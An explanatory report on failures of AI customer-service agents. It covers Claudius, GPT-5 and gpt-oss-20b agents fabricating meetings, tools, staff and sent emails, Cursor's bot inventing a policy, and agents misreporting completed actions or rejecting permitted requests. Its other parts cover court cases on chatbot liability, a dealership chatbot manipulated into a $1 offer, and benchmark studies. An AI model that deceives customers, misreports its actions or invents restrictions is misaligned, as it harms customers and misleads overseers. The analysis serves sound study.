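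### A payment account and a blue blazer

The office shop in Project Vend took payments through Venmo, a payment app. Anthropic reports that, for a time, Claudius told customers to send money to an account it had made up. The operator could easily have prevented this. A shop's account details rarely change, so a program could have inserted the real ones into every payment request instead of leaving the model to write them.

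On the afternoon of March 31, 2025, Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in The Simpsons.

The next morning, Claudius told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry goods, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. Then it realized that the date was April 1. Its notes described a meeting where security staff told it that someone had modified it to believe it was human, as an April Fool's joke. That meeting never happened either, but Claudius went back to normal after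 giving employees this explanation.

Anthropic doesn't know what triggered this. Claudius did have some false information, since its instructions described email when it was actually using Slack. A single episode with a model from early 2025 can't show how common such behaviour is, but it does show a risk in letting agents keep notes, because an agent can later mistake its note about an invented meeting for a record of a real one.

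### A purchasing tool and a pricing team

Andon Labs caught an agent running on GPT-5 describing a tool it didn't have. Axel, an employee, asked how it was using Amazon. The agent said an internal script logged in to the company's account, put the item in the cart and stopped at the last page so that a person could place the order. When Axel said he didn't think the tool existed, the agent said it ran on a server he couldn't see. He asked for its name, and the agent gave one, along with five inputs and a checkout link that expired after 15 minutes. Axel then brought up possibly shutting the agent down and asked if it was completely sure. It offered to stop preparing carts and just send links, which still implied that it had been preparing them.

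Another agent ran on gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. Lukas, also from Andon Labs, asked who made sure its prices were fair. The agent described a four-person pricing team, with at least two members reviewing every change. When Lukas asked for their names, the model noted in its reasoning before answering that it had no actual names and shouldn't fabricate real ones. It then named Alex Martinez, Priya Patel, Maria Chen and Luis Gomez.

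Lukas also asked an agent running on this model for the latest monthly safety inspection report, which didn't exist. The agent acknowledged in its reasoning that it had no file and no way to send email. It still gave him a link and a summary that reported no fire hazards, and claimed to have emailed him the PDF.

Andon Labs finds it hard to tell deception from hallucination and forgetfulness. It thinks most of its agents' false statements are unintentional. The right information has dropped out of the context window or the agent has forgotten to check, and it apologises when corrected. But Andon Labs regards the cases above as closer to intentional deception, and thinks the agents made things up to please a customer. The GPT-5 agent's behaviour supports this view, because it persisted even though Axel gave it several chances to admit the mistake.

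A simpler explanation is that the agent was continuing a story. Axel's first question assumed that the agent could use Amazon in some way, and after the first answer, the context window contained a confident description of a script. The easiest way to answer his next questions was to add details typical of such scripts. One way to test this would be to show a fresh copy of the model the conversation and the same list of tools, and tell it that another agent wrote the replies. If the copy also treated the script as real, the earlier text would be enough to explain why the agent persisted. If the copy immediately recognized that the script was invented, the original agent probably had what it needed to recognize this too.

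The simpler explanation fits gpt-oss-20b less well, because the truth had already appeared in its reasoning. By the standard that Andon Labs later applied in its simulations, the four names and the claim about the email were both lies. But the reasoning is muddled and shows little sign of a plan to hide anything. It goes through one unsatisfactory answer after another, labels the names placeholders, and ends with something that looks like what Lukas asked for.

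A customer loses just as much whether an agent lacks information or contradicts what it has already found, but the remedies differ. An agent that lacks information needs better records. These would not have helped with the inspection report, because the model had already established that it had nothing to send. The model needed to tell the customer that, or a check needed to stop it from claiming otherwise.

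Such checks are hard to automate. Andon Labs uses other models to monitor its agents, but gives them only a short stretch of messages at a time to save money. These models often can't verify a statement, and a reference to an invented pricing team doesn't look harmful.

### A login rule at Cursor

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding assistant, were logged out when they switched devices. One of them contacted support and got an email from "Sam", a bot, citing a rule that Cursor did not have. eWeek quotes the email as describing "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

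Goldman (2025) writes in *A customer support AI went rogue* that the news spread quickly among developers and led to reports of cancelled subscriptions. Michael Truell, a cofounder, apologised on Reddit for the incorrect answer and said the company was investigating a bug that logged users out.

Customers left over an invented rule, and anyone who believed the rule had no reason to report the bug. If the bot had said it didn't know why the logouts were happening, the answer would have been less satisfying, but the problem would have reached someone who could fix it.

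### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A Cursor subscriber who disliked the answer could cancel, but Jake Moffatt had already paid for two flights. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family.

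The chatbot answered that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline doesn't accept requests after travel. Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the reduction on November 17. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline refused to pay.

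Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The phrase "separate legal entity" comes from Rivers's summary of the argument, though accounts of the case, such as Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026), often attribute it to the airline.

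Rivers treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation, which has five parts. Moffatt had to show that:

- Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care
- the chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading
- the airline had been careless in making it
- Moffatt had reasonably relied on it
- this reliance had caused a loss

Rivers found for Moffatt on all five. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada couldn't explain why the linked page deserved more trust than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Rivers also accepted that Moffatt would not have paid full fare to fly at such short notice. The airline also tried to rely on its contract terms but never submitted the relevant text.

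The tribunal awarded C$650.88 for the difference in fares, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. (Two of its additions are off by $10, both in the airline's favor, so the difference should have been C$670.88.)

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. *A Word of Caution*, by the law firm McMillan, notes that the decision leaves it unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. If it only displayed stored text, a person made the mistake. Rivers's reasoning applies either way, because he held the airline responsible for both static pages and chatbots.

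### Why nobody got a car for a dollar

In 2023, Chris Bakke told the chatbot of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, to agree with anything the customer said, however ridiculous, and to end every reply by calling it a legally binding offer, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. The chatbot then agreed to sell him a new Chevrolet Tahoe, an SUV that costs at least $60,000, for $1. The dealership didn't honor the deal and took the chatbot down, according to Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots*.

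No court ruled on the Tahoe, but under the test in Moffatt's case, Bakke would almost certainly have failed to show that he had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer. He had dictated the words himself, the price was absurd, and he hadn't spent anything because of them. Moffatt had asked an ordinary question, received a believable answer and bought two tickets because of it.

Agency law, which governs when one party can act for another, makes a similar distinction. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* separates actual authority, what the business allowed the chatbot to do, from apparent authority, what the business led customers to believe the chatbot could do. In its example, a chatbot with no power to grant discounts gave a customer a discount code. The checkout rejected the code, but the customer paid a deposit on a large order anyway and put the code in the comments. The owner refunded the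 deposit and cancelled the order. The rejection gave the customer some reason to doubt the offer, so their claim to have relied on it looks weaker than Moffatt's.

Zack Giacomelli, a Toronto car owner, had a better case than either because he hadn't tricked the chatbot or known that it was one, and the price it offered was reasonable. He asked BMW Toronto whether it would buy back his BMW X3, and "Quinn from BMW Toronto" texted him an offer of C$27,162.79, exactly what he still owed on his car loan. According to Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer*, a salesperson then called to say that Quinn was a chatbot and the real offer was C$20,000. The dealership honored the first figure after the broadcaster CBC got in touch.

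If reliance is what matters in court, plausible errors are the most likely to cost an operator money. They are also easier to miss: an employee reviewing a day's conversations would notice an offer to sell a car for $1, but could easily overlook an invented 90-day refund rule.

### Later decisions

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, decided a case about a beauty clinic's chatbot on May 12, 2026. The judgment, available from Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that sued, quotes three of the chatbot's answers. When asked whether the clinic's two managing directors, known on television as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the chatbot said they were. It gave them a different specialist title in each of the next two answers, and ended all three by offering an appointment. Neither man had completed any specialist training, and two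 of the three titles don't exist.

The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so its answers weren't the clinic's own conduct. The court held that the chatbot was a technical tool under the clinic's control, noting that the clinic had easily stopped the false answers once the association complained. The clinic also argued that consumers know AI makes mistakes and will check its answers. The court thought that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that the clinic would hardly have used a chatbot if its customers distrusted chatbots.

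The association didn't have to show that any patient had lost money, because it was asking the court to forbid the claims, not to award damages. The clinic faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each future violation. The court explicitly left open whether a company is also responsible for false answers that a user provokes with leading questions, which is closer to what Bakke did. It also allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

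A Chinese court, by contrast, did not enforce an AI's promise. In June 2025, a user asked an AI app about a university, and it gave him false information about a campus. When he objected, it promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue. He sued for 9,999 yuan. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in January 2026, and neither side appealed, according to Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG. The court held that an AI can't make a binding declaration of intent because it has no legal personality. Sixth Tone reports that the court also dismissed the claim because the developer had not authorised the system to speak on its behalf.

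That ground may not help a shop. The app was a general assistant answering a question about somebody else's university, whereas a shop puts its agent in the support channel to speak for the shop. Chinese courts also require fault, so an error alone doesn't make a provider liable, and clear warnings to users count in its favor. *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, suggests the opposite trend in the Canadian and German cases, where courts may in effect be holding companies liable even without fault for what chatbots on their own websites tell consumers. DLA Piper cautions that neither case involved a major incident or a high-level court.

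DLA Piper knew of no similar US decision as of June 2026. A 2025 California law bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, although they can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable. In Britain, a business is responsible for its agent's conduct as it would be for an employee's, even if another company built the agent. Breaking consumer law can cost the business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

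### Answering only from company documents

A common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches the company's documents for passages related to the customer's question and adds them to the context window. The operator's instructions tell the model to answer only from those passages. This works best when the answer is written down. Air Canada's bereavement page stated the right rule, and a chatbot given that page would probably have repeated it. Retrieval may also help a company in court, at least in China, where Liang lists it among the safeguards that have helped providers defend against claims.

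The German clinic's case suggests that a chatbot can make false claims when its documents don't contain the answer. The clinic told the court that its chatbot drew only on its own website texts and lists of common questions. The association could neither confirm nor deny this, but both sides agreed that those texts contained no false claim about the directors' qualifications. The website had at some point advertised that other doctors at the clinic were specialists, so the model may have confused the directors with them. An operator can instruct the model to tell customers when no passage answers their question, but this works only if the model correctly identifies those cases.

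After the complaint, the clinic instructed the chatbot to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the German word for a medical specialist, and added a filter to remove the word from its answers. This stopped the false claims, but presumably also stops the chatbot from correctly calling a doctor a specialist. The changes don't prevent it from inventing other facts, such as how many operations a doctor has performed.

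An agent can also misinterpret correct data. According to The Drive, BMW Toronto's sales manager said an employee's miscommunication led the chatbot to mistake the amount Giacomelli owed for the amount the dealership would pay. The figure was accurate to the cent, so checking that it appeared in the records would not have caught the error.

An agent's claims about what it has done can be checked against the log of tool calls, but not against company documents, which don't record whether it sent an email a minute ago. A scaffold can hold back any message claiming that an email was sent unless the log contains a successful call to the email program. Better still, the email program can write the confirmation itself.

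An operator can list in an agent's documents the promises it may make, but the agent can still make others. The operator could announce that only offers with a reference number from its sales system are valid. That might not protect it from a customer who never saw the announcement, since Moffatt won even though the correct rule was one click away. BMW Toronto intended Quinn to pass on only offers made by people. It has since decided that employees will present all buy-back offers themselves.

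## Misunderstanding what the customer wants

An agent can follow the policy, check the records and still do the wrong thing because it has misunderstood the request. A dialogue gap is a misunderstanding of what the customer wants that nobody corrects during the conversation. If the customer notices the mistake two messages later and the agent corrects it, she has lost only a little time.

Suppose a customer writes that her new lamp has a broken switch and she needs to send it back. The agent finds the order and offers to set up the return. She says yes, and asks if it will get here by Friday. The agent answers that it will arrive by email today. She thanks the agent, and it says everything is done.

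The customer was asking about a replacement lamp, but the agent was talking about the return label and has arranged a refund. It should have asked in its first reply whether she wanted her money back or a new lamp. It could also have asked when she mentioned Friday, since she had no obvious reason to need a return label by then. She told the agent nothing false, and the agent didn't break any rule. It asked her to confirm, but "set up the return" could have meant either a replacement or a refund.

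### How an early guess becomes a mistake

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how models perform when they have to piece a request together. They split 600 complete instructions, such as maths problems and requests for computer code, into small pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per message.

In one problem, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then says that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and finally that 2 melt every 15 minutes. Three hours looks like the answer until the user mentions the melting. The right answer is five hours, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour. A model that has already answered "three hours" must discard its earlier work.

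Laban and colleagues ran 15 models ten times on each task, producing more than 200,000 conversations. They summarize the result as a fall in scores from about 90% to 65%, though the average relative loss across all tasks was 39%. When they put all the pieces into a single message as a list, the models kept 95% of their original score, so the new wording didn't cause the fall. One kind of task, turning a request into program calls, is close to what a service agent does. GPT-4.1's score on it fell from 94.7% to 62.9%, and the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that ran Anthropic's first office shop, fell from 95.4% to 33.3%.

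Most of the loss came from models performing less consistently from one run to the next. A model's score in its better runs (the 90th percentile) fell by 16% on average, but the gap between its better and worse runs (the 10th percentile) more than doubled, to about 50 points. Making the models' word choice less random barely helped.

Laban and colleagues trace the problem to models giving a full answer before they have all the details and filling the gaps with assumptions. The model rereads that answer at the next step and can mistake its own assumptions for the user's requirements. When a new detail arrives, it tends to patch the old answer instead of starting again. As the answers get longer, they contain more assumptions. Models also gave too much weight to the first and last messages, so they could miss details from the middle of the conversation.

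Few people reveal a request in such small pieces, but GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable even when the instruction came in only two. The models also weren't told that details might be missing, so the test measured their default behavior. A company can give its agent better instructions.

### Newer models and changing requests

Models released in 2026 do better on some of this. Xie and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on part of the same test with an ordinary simulated user. It scored 89.9% on maths (GPT-4.1 scored 70.7% in the original study), 65.2% on database queries (GPT-4.1 scored 46.0%) and 52.6% on program calls (GPT-4.1 scored 62.9%). The two studies used different selections of tasks and different simulated users, so these figures are only roughly comparable. They suggest progress in maths and database queries, but none in program calls, which matter most to a service agent.

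Customers also change what they ask for. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) describe a user who asks for a restaurant in New York. She might later mention that she is vegan, change New York to Brooklyn, or ask the agent to book a table instead of finding a restaurant. To test how models handle such changes, the researchers took tasks with known answers and invented earlier messages leading up to each task. The last request was always the original task, so they could still use its answer key.

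The table shows how GPT-5.5 did when the user made each kind of change twice:

| What the user did | Maths | Database queries | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated everything at once | 99.0% | 80.0% | 65.0% |
| Added details later | 96.0% | 76.0% | 46.0% |
| Changed details | 97.0% | 77.0% | 61.0% |
| Switched to a new task | 87.5% | 65.0% | 62.0% |
| All three | 80.5% | 71.0% | 57.0% |

Adding details later no longer hurts performance much in maths, but it still hurts a lot in search, where the model may spend many steps looking for the wrong thing. In the other two columns, switching tasks hurts more than any other single change. The agent has to drop the old goal while keeping the facts that still apply, such as the city and the diet.

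Tack and colleagues also had an older model, GPT-5.1, identify what the user currently wanted after each message. It was right 98% of the time after the user had added two details, but only 82% after the user had switched tasks twice. Misreading the request is only part of the problem. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 a correct summary of the request at every turn, its database score after task switches rose from 65% to 75%, still short of the 80% it got from a single message, apparently because the rest of the conversation still distracted it.

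Agents that look up answers in documents have the same difficulty. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that some of these systems did worse as soon as a question was rephrased as a series of clues, while others found the right passage but failed to use it in later turns. The loss isn't inevitable, since at least one model kept nearly all of its single-question accuracy.

### Users who contradict themselves

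If a customer says two incompatible things, the agent has to ask which is true. *HoosierHelp* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do this. Its simulated users need food, housing or other help in Indiana, and the agent searches a database of 3,971 real services. The agent has to find out what the user needs, where she lives, when she is free, how she can apply and which documents she has.

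A contradictory user says, for example, that Thursday morning works for her and also that she can't do Thursday morning, but she gives the real answer if the agent asks. A rambling user mentions her county along with her lost paperwork and her buzzing phone. A user with an unsupported request asks the agent to pay her electricity bill, when it can only find a service that helps with bills. An impatient user answers the agent's questions but complains about them.

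The table shows how often each agent's search matched the user's requirements exactly:

| Model | Cooperative | Impatient | Rambling | Unsupported request | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 66.7% | 43.8% | 33.3% | 31.3% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 64.6% | 33.3% | 43.8% | 35.4% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 43.8% | 22.9% | 16.7% | 20.8% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.3% | 52.1% | 41.7% | 33.3% | 8.3% |
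| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.1% | 47.9% | 37.5% | 29.2% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 47.9% | 41.7% | 14.6% | 14.6% | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 54.2% | 50.0% | 25.0% | 10.4% | 10.4% |

Every model stayed below 15% with contradictory users. Agents often recommended the right service even after an inexact search. GPT-5.4 recommended the right service in 64.2% of all conversations, although only 38.8% of its searches were exact. That is partly luck, and the agent recommends the wrong service when the requirement it left out matters, such as a document the user doesn't have.

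The test's eight-turn limit may explain some of the failures. Five of the seven models averaged more than 7.4 turns with contradictory users, so some conversations probably ended before the agent could recommend anything. The quickest model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, averaged about four turns, well under the limit. It recommended the right service half the time, more often than any other model, but still got the search right in only 14.6% of these conversations.

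Agents stopped asking questions too soon when users were impatient. Qwen3.6-27B averaged 5.9 turns with cooperative users and 3.7 with impatient ones, and its exact searches fell by almost half. The impatient users would have answered more questions if it had asked.

In half of the conversations, no service met the user's first preference, and she mentioned an acceptable alternative only if the agent asked. GPT-5.4 recommended correctly 72.5% of the time when the first preference was available and 55.8% when it wasn't. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the rates were 85.0% and 38.3%. Li and colleagues found that many agents gave up after an empty search, dropped too many requirements, or forgot some of them when they tried again.

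### Making customers difficult but the task possible

Researchers who write difficult simulated customers by hand can miss the habits that a particular agent handles badly. They can also make a customer so difficult that no agent could help her. Xie and colleagues designed their automated search to avoid both problems.

The search starts with an ordinary simulated customer, and a written persona describes how she behaves. After the agent attempts some tasks with this customer, a second model, GPT-5.5, reads the conversations and rewrites part of the persona to expose a weakness in the agent. For instance, it may have the customer raise her second request late. The persona can't refer to particular orders or dates, so it also works on new tasks.

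Two more models then read the failed conversations and look for mistakes by the customer that made the task impossible, such as an invented fact. If more than 5% of the failures contain such a mistake, the search rejects the persona. After 15 rounds, the persona that causes the most failures is tested on new tasks. When the search ran without the check for customer mistakes, the final persona lowered GPT-5.4's score on the telecom tasks by 10.5 points instead of 25.3. Xie and colleagues suggest that the unchecked search finds ways to spoil particular tasks, and that these don't carry over to new ones.

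GPT-5.4 did worse with the evolved customers in all 12 settings, by 5.8 to 33.7 points. Across seven agents and four kinds of task, the median loss was 22.9 points. The losses were smaller in the settings closest to an ordinary shop. GPT-5.4 fell from 78.4% to 71.6% on retail tasks and from 86.7% to 76.7% on airline tasks, and chance could explain either drop. The evidence of a drop is stronger for deliveries and for telecom, where customers must also carry out steps on their own phones.

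As in other tests, the results depend on which model plays the customer. When two other models played the same telecom persona, GPT-5.4 lost only 4.3 and 4.9 points instead of 25.3, so it is hard to say how much a real customer with these habits would lower the agent's performance.

Simple kinds of difficult customer behavior seem to affect agents less than they used to. Shim and colleagues reported in 2025 that four types of difficult customer, including impatient and off-topic ones, made leading agents fail more often and make up more information. Xie and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 with the same four types and found that none lowered its retail score. The largest drop in any domain was 14.2 points, with off-topic customers in telecom.

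They sorted the agents' avoidable mistakes into six kinds. Apart from the laptop order, the examples here are invented:

- **Trusting an unchecked report.** A customer says her phone's mobile data is on, and the agent doesn't run the test that would show it is off.
- **Acting on part of a request.** She confirms one of two items, and the agent uses up the order's only permitted change without asking about the other.
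- **Inventing a restriction.** The agent rejects a combination that the rules allow, as it did when the customer wanted a different laptop and a new address.
- **Dropping a conditional request.** She wants an exchange only if the black version is in stock, and the agent gives up instead of checking the stock.
- **Assuming a tool is missing.** The agent says it can't look up a delivery, although it can.
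- **Stopping at the first option.** It books the first suitable flight without looking for a cheaper one, or changes the first order that seems to match.

Asking the customer would keep the agent from acting on only part of a request, and sometimes from changing the wrong order. In most other cases the agent should check its records or tools, and asking would only waste the customer's time.

An agent can also stop asking questions too early. In one programming task, an agent asked the customer several questions in one message about a function that describes the weather, and she answered only the first. The agent then made up the limits for temperature and wind, so the function returned "freezing with a light breeze" when it should have returned "cold and gentle". With the ordinary simulated customer, one follow-up question was enough to get the missing details.

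### What speech adds

An agent on the phone can misunderstand customers by mishearing them. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI on 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks. A text agent running on GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks. The voice agents completed 31% to 51% when callers spoke clearly with American accents, and 26% to 38% when the calls included other accents, background noise and interruptions.

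Those scores are already out of date. *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a public leaderboard on which OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 had reached 84.7% on English tasks by the end of October 2026. The older results are still useful because Ray and colleagues tested each difficulty separately. On the shop tasks, accents lowered the three agents' scores by 10 points on average, interruptions and similar behaviour by 7, and noise by 4. The differences between companies were large, with accents lowering the score of xAI's agent by 18 points and Google's by only 1. The accents came from synthetic voices, so real speakers might fare differently.

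Names and email addresses caused the most trouble, because an agent that gets them wrong can't find the customer's account. Ray and colleagues had instructed every agent to ask callers to spell them, but agents misheard the letters too, and some stopped responding after several failed attempts. Asking again is little use if the agent keeps mishearing the answer, so an operator needs another way to identify callers, such as a code sent to their phone.

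Callers also talk while the agent is talking. Some of it is meant for the agent, such as a correction, and some isn't, such as "mm-hmm" or a remark to someone else in the room. OpenAI's agent in this test always answered its callers, but it ignored sounds that needed no response only 6% of the time. Google's ignored them 54% of the time, but left almost a third of callers' turns unanswered.

He et al. studied callers who change their minds while the agent is still working. The caller makes five requests at once, and the tools take between 5 and 60 seconds to return results. While waiting, she asks for one result first, withdraws a request or adds a new one. On average, five commercial voice agents reported everything they should have in 80% of cases when she changed nothing. This fell to 74% when she withdrew a request, 68% when she changed the order and 59% when she added a request. Three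 of the agents always reported the added result but left out some of the earlier ones. GPT Live 1.0 often reported results the caller no longer wanted, respecting her withdrawal in only 40% of cases.

The best agent reported everything in only 55% of scenarios. It managed 75% to 80% for each of the three kinds of change separately, so the 55% seems to include only scenarios in which it handled all three. Each condition had just 20 cases, so small differences between agents are unreliable.

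When a caller interrupts a voice agent, the agent may misjudge what she has already heard, a problem that text chats rarely have. The program may send speech several seconds before her phone plays it, and the agent may treat the unplayed words as said. If those words mentioned a cancellation fee, the agent could answer her question and move on without her ever hearing about the fee. In the test by He and colleagues, agents were instructed to resume an unfinished report after either a request to pause or a question. They did so 74% of the time after a request to pause, but only 49% of the time after a question. After a question, GPT Live 1.0 left out 7% of the information and OpenAI's Realtime 2 left out 80%.

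Impatient callers cause problems for voice agents too. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 voice agents on 3,300 simulated calls to a bank's card service. The agents completed between 43% and 71% of their calls. The bank's policy required them to offer to freeze a lost card before replacing it. When an impatient caller tried to skip this offer, the agents handled only 13 of 33 calls correctly.

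Some agents also misreported what they had done, which makes a misunderstanding harder for the caller to spot. One agent said it had cancelled a pending replacement card and ordered another, but it had only ordered the new one. The caller would have no reason to correct it until two cards arrived.

### When a question is worth asking

Every question takes up the customer's time, and many customers have already explained themselves once. A question is worth asking if it is likely to save more than it costs. Let p be the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, L the cost of acting on a wrong guess, r the chance that the question exposes the error, and c the cost of the question to the customer, including her annoyance. The agent should ask if:

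p × r × L > c

Suppose a question costs the customer the equivalent of 50 cents and would reveal a wrong guess nine times out of ten. If the shop sends back the wrong lamp and fixing the mistake costs $12, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above about 5%. For a nonrefundable $400 ticket, it should ask whenever that chance is above about one in 700. If it is only choosing which lamp's picture to show first, it should show one without asking, because the customer can correct it as easily as she could answer a question.

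Estimating p is hard because agents are poor judges of their own mistakes, as their confidence ratings on *τ-bench* showed. An operator therefore shouldn't leave the decision about when to ask a question entirely to the model. A program can require the agent to ask whenever a search finds two matching orders, or when the customer has two cards and hasn't said which to use. It can also delay an irreversible action until all the customer's requests are resolved. It shouldn't require a question if a record already has the answer, or if every plausible meaning leads to the same action.

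How the agent words its question also matters, because a customer who lets wrong assumptions stand, as some did in the study by Xie and colleagues, may say yes to almost any summary. "Would you like a refund or a new lamp?" makes her choose, whereas "Shall I set up the return?" lets her agree without noticing the misunderstanding. If the agent asks about several things at once, it needs to check that she has answered all of them.

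An agent's questions can also help an impostor. In the bank calls, some callers failed the identity check and then tried to find out which detail was wrong. Agents handled this correctly in 13 of 33 calls. If an agent asks "Could you check the address?", an impostor learns that the name was right. Saying only that the details don't match is safer, and Meyer and colleagues required the bank's agent to do this.

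### What prompting has achieved

None of these studies trained a model to ask better questions or compared the same agent with and without an instruction to clarify. HoosierHelp comes closest, and its longer conversations didn't reliably bring better results. Extra turns helped only when the agent asked about the right thing and remembered the answer. The spelling instruction in *τ-Voice* is also discouraging, though the problem there was that the agents misheard.

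Better evidence supports repeating what the customer has already said. Laban and colleagues had the simulated user restate every earlier detail in each new message, which raised GPT-4o's average on four kinds of task from 59.1% to 65.3%. A single complete restatement at the end raised it to 76.6%, compared with 93.0% when the user gave the whole instruction at once. Tack and colleagues told GPT-5.5 at every turn to reread the conversation carefully, which helped on database tasks, but less than giving it a correct summary.

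Starting a new conversation could work better, because the model then doesn't see its earlier guesses. Laban and colleagues advise users who get stuck to ask the model to list everything they have told it, then to start a new conversation with that list. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* found that consolidating the conversation could fully restore accuracy for some document retrieval methods. A scaffold can do this without bothering the customer, by keeping a list of her requirements and giving it to a fresh copy of the model before any important action.

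However, the list has to be correct. The summaries that helped GPT-5.5 came from the test's record of what the user wanted, which no shop has. A summary written by the agent would include any misunderstanding the agent had, so the customer needs to see it before the agent acts, and it needs to state the consequences. For the broken lamp, the summary might be: "Refund $45 to your card. We won't send a replacement."

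## Planning when the customer can change the plan

An agent can understand what a customer wants and still fail to deliver it because of a planning gap. It may take the steps in a bad order, act before checking that the whole request is possible, or stick to its plan after the customer has changed the situation.

A planning gap can be told from a dialogue gap by asking whether the agent would have acted correctly given a perfect written request. An agent with a planning gap would still fail. The agent that refunded the broken lamp would probably have sent a new one if a written request had asked for a replacement, so its failure was a dialogue gap. If the customer changes her mind halfway through, the written request has to change at the same moment, and the test is whether the agent then changes its plan.

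### An order that allows one change

τ²-bench, the 2025 successor to τ-bench, includes a shop with a strict rule about pending orders. According to the policy that Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) published with the test, the agent can change the items in an order only once, and afterward it can neither change nor cancel that order. One change can cover several items. The agent can cancel a whole order, but not a single item in it.

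Suppose a customer has a lamp, a kettle and a rug on order. She asks the agent to change the lamp to black, change the kettle to a larger size and cancel the rug. The agent starts by finding a black lamp, reads the details back to her, gets a yes and makes the change. This change closes the order to further edits, so the agent can no longer change the kettle or cancel anything. She has to wait for the parcel and send back the kettle and the rug.

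A better agent would have noticed that it couldn't cancel only the rug, and would have told her so before changing the order. It could have offered to change the lamp and the kettle together and let her return the rug after delivery, or to cancel the whole order so that she could reorder the two items she wanted. Once the agent has changed only the lamp, it can no longer offer either option.

Her message was clear, so this is a planning gap. If she had mentioned the kettle and the rug only after the agent changed the lamp, the same loss would be a dialogue gap, because a complete note would have prevented it. Under the shop's policy, the agent should also try to prevent this by reminding customers to name every item they want to change.

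The customer's confirmation didn't help, because the agent asked only about the black lamp. Before each change, the agent should have checked whether every other open request would still be possible afterward. Three requests can be handled in only six sequences, so a program could try them all on a copy of the order.

### How often the order of steps is to blame

Doing tasks in the wrong order seems to cause few failures on its own. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tested agents at a simulated bank whose rules and product details fill 698 documents. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise her credit limit. The bank automatically rejects an increase while a dispute is pending, so the agent has to finish the dispute before requesting the increase. Many agents simply handled the requests in the order the customer made them.

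The researchers had language models explain the failed conversations and then grouped the explanations. Ordering mistakes made up about 5%. About 14.5% came from products that affect each other, such as when an agent recommended an account with a promotional bonus even though another account paid more without one. About 23% came from poor searching and unwarranted assumptions, and many of these are closer to dialogue gaps.

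Finding the right rules was only part of the difficulty. Even with all the documents a task required, the best agent passed only 39.7% of the tasks. This figure doesn't show how many failures came from bad planning and how many from misreading a rule or a customer.

The bank's simulated customers can also change the situation. In one of the researchers' examples, a customer waits until the agent has frozen all three of her debit cards, then says she has found one in a jacket pocket. *τ-knowledge* (2026), by Sierra, the company that develops these tests, describes how newer models handle such changes. The strongest models searched the documents again when a customer mentioned something new, such as a medical emergency. Weaker models kept to their first strategy. Others completed the task but added a step nobody had asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute along with a request for a new card.

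Agents also act before checking even in tasks that involve no customer. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 runs by three models on office-style computer tasks and found that the models often guessed how a database was organized instead of looking. A wrong guess often produces an error message, and the agent can try again, but the shop's program would have accepted the change to the lamp without an error.

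### Most steps are harmless

Cuadron and colleagues, whose audit corrected the τ-bench answer keys, also counted the missing or surplus calls in each run relative to a reference solution. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each missing or surplus call that changed a record cut the odds of success by 96%, compared with 19% for each missing or surplus lookup.

If an agent would otherwise pass a task 80% of the time, its odds of success are 4 to 1. A 96% cut in those odds leaves 0.16 to 1, or a success rate of about 14%, while a 19% cut leaves a rate of about 76%. For the three models tested, the cut in odds for a record-changing mismatch ranged from 87% to 96% on airline tasks and from 55% to 92% on shop tasks.

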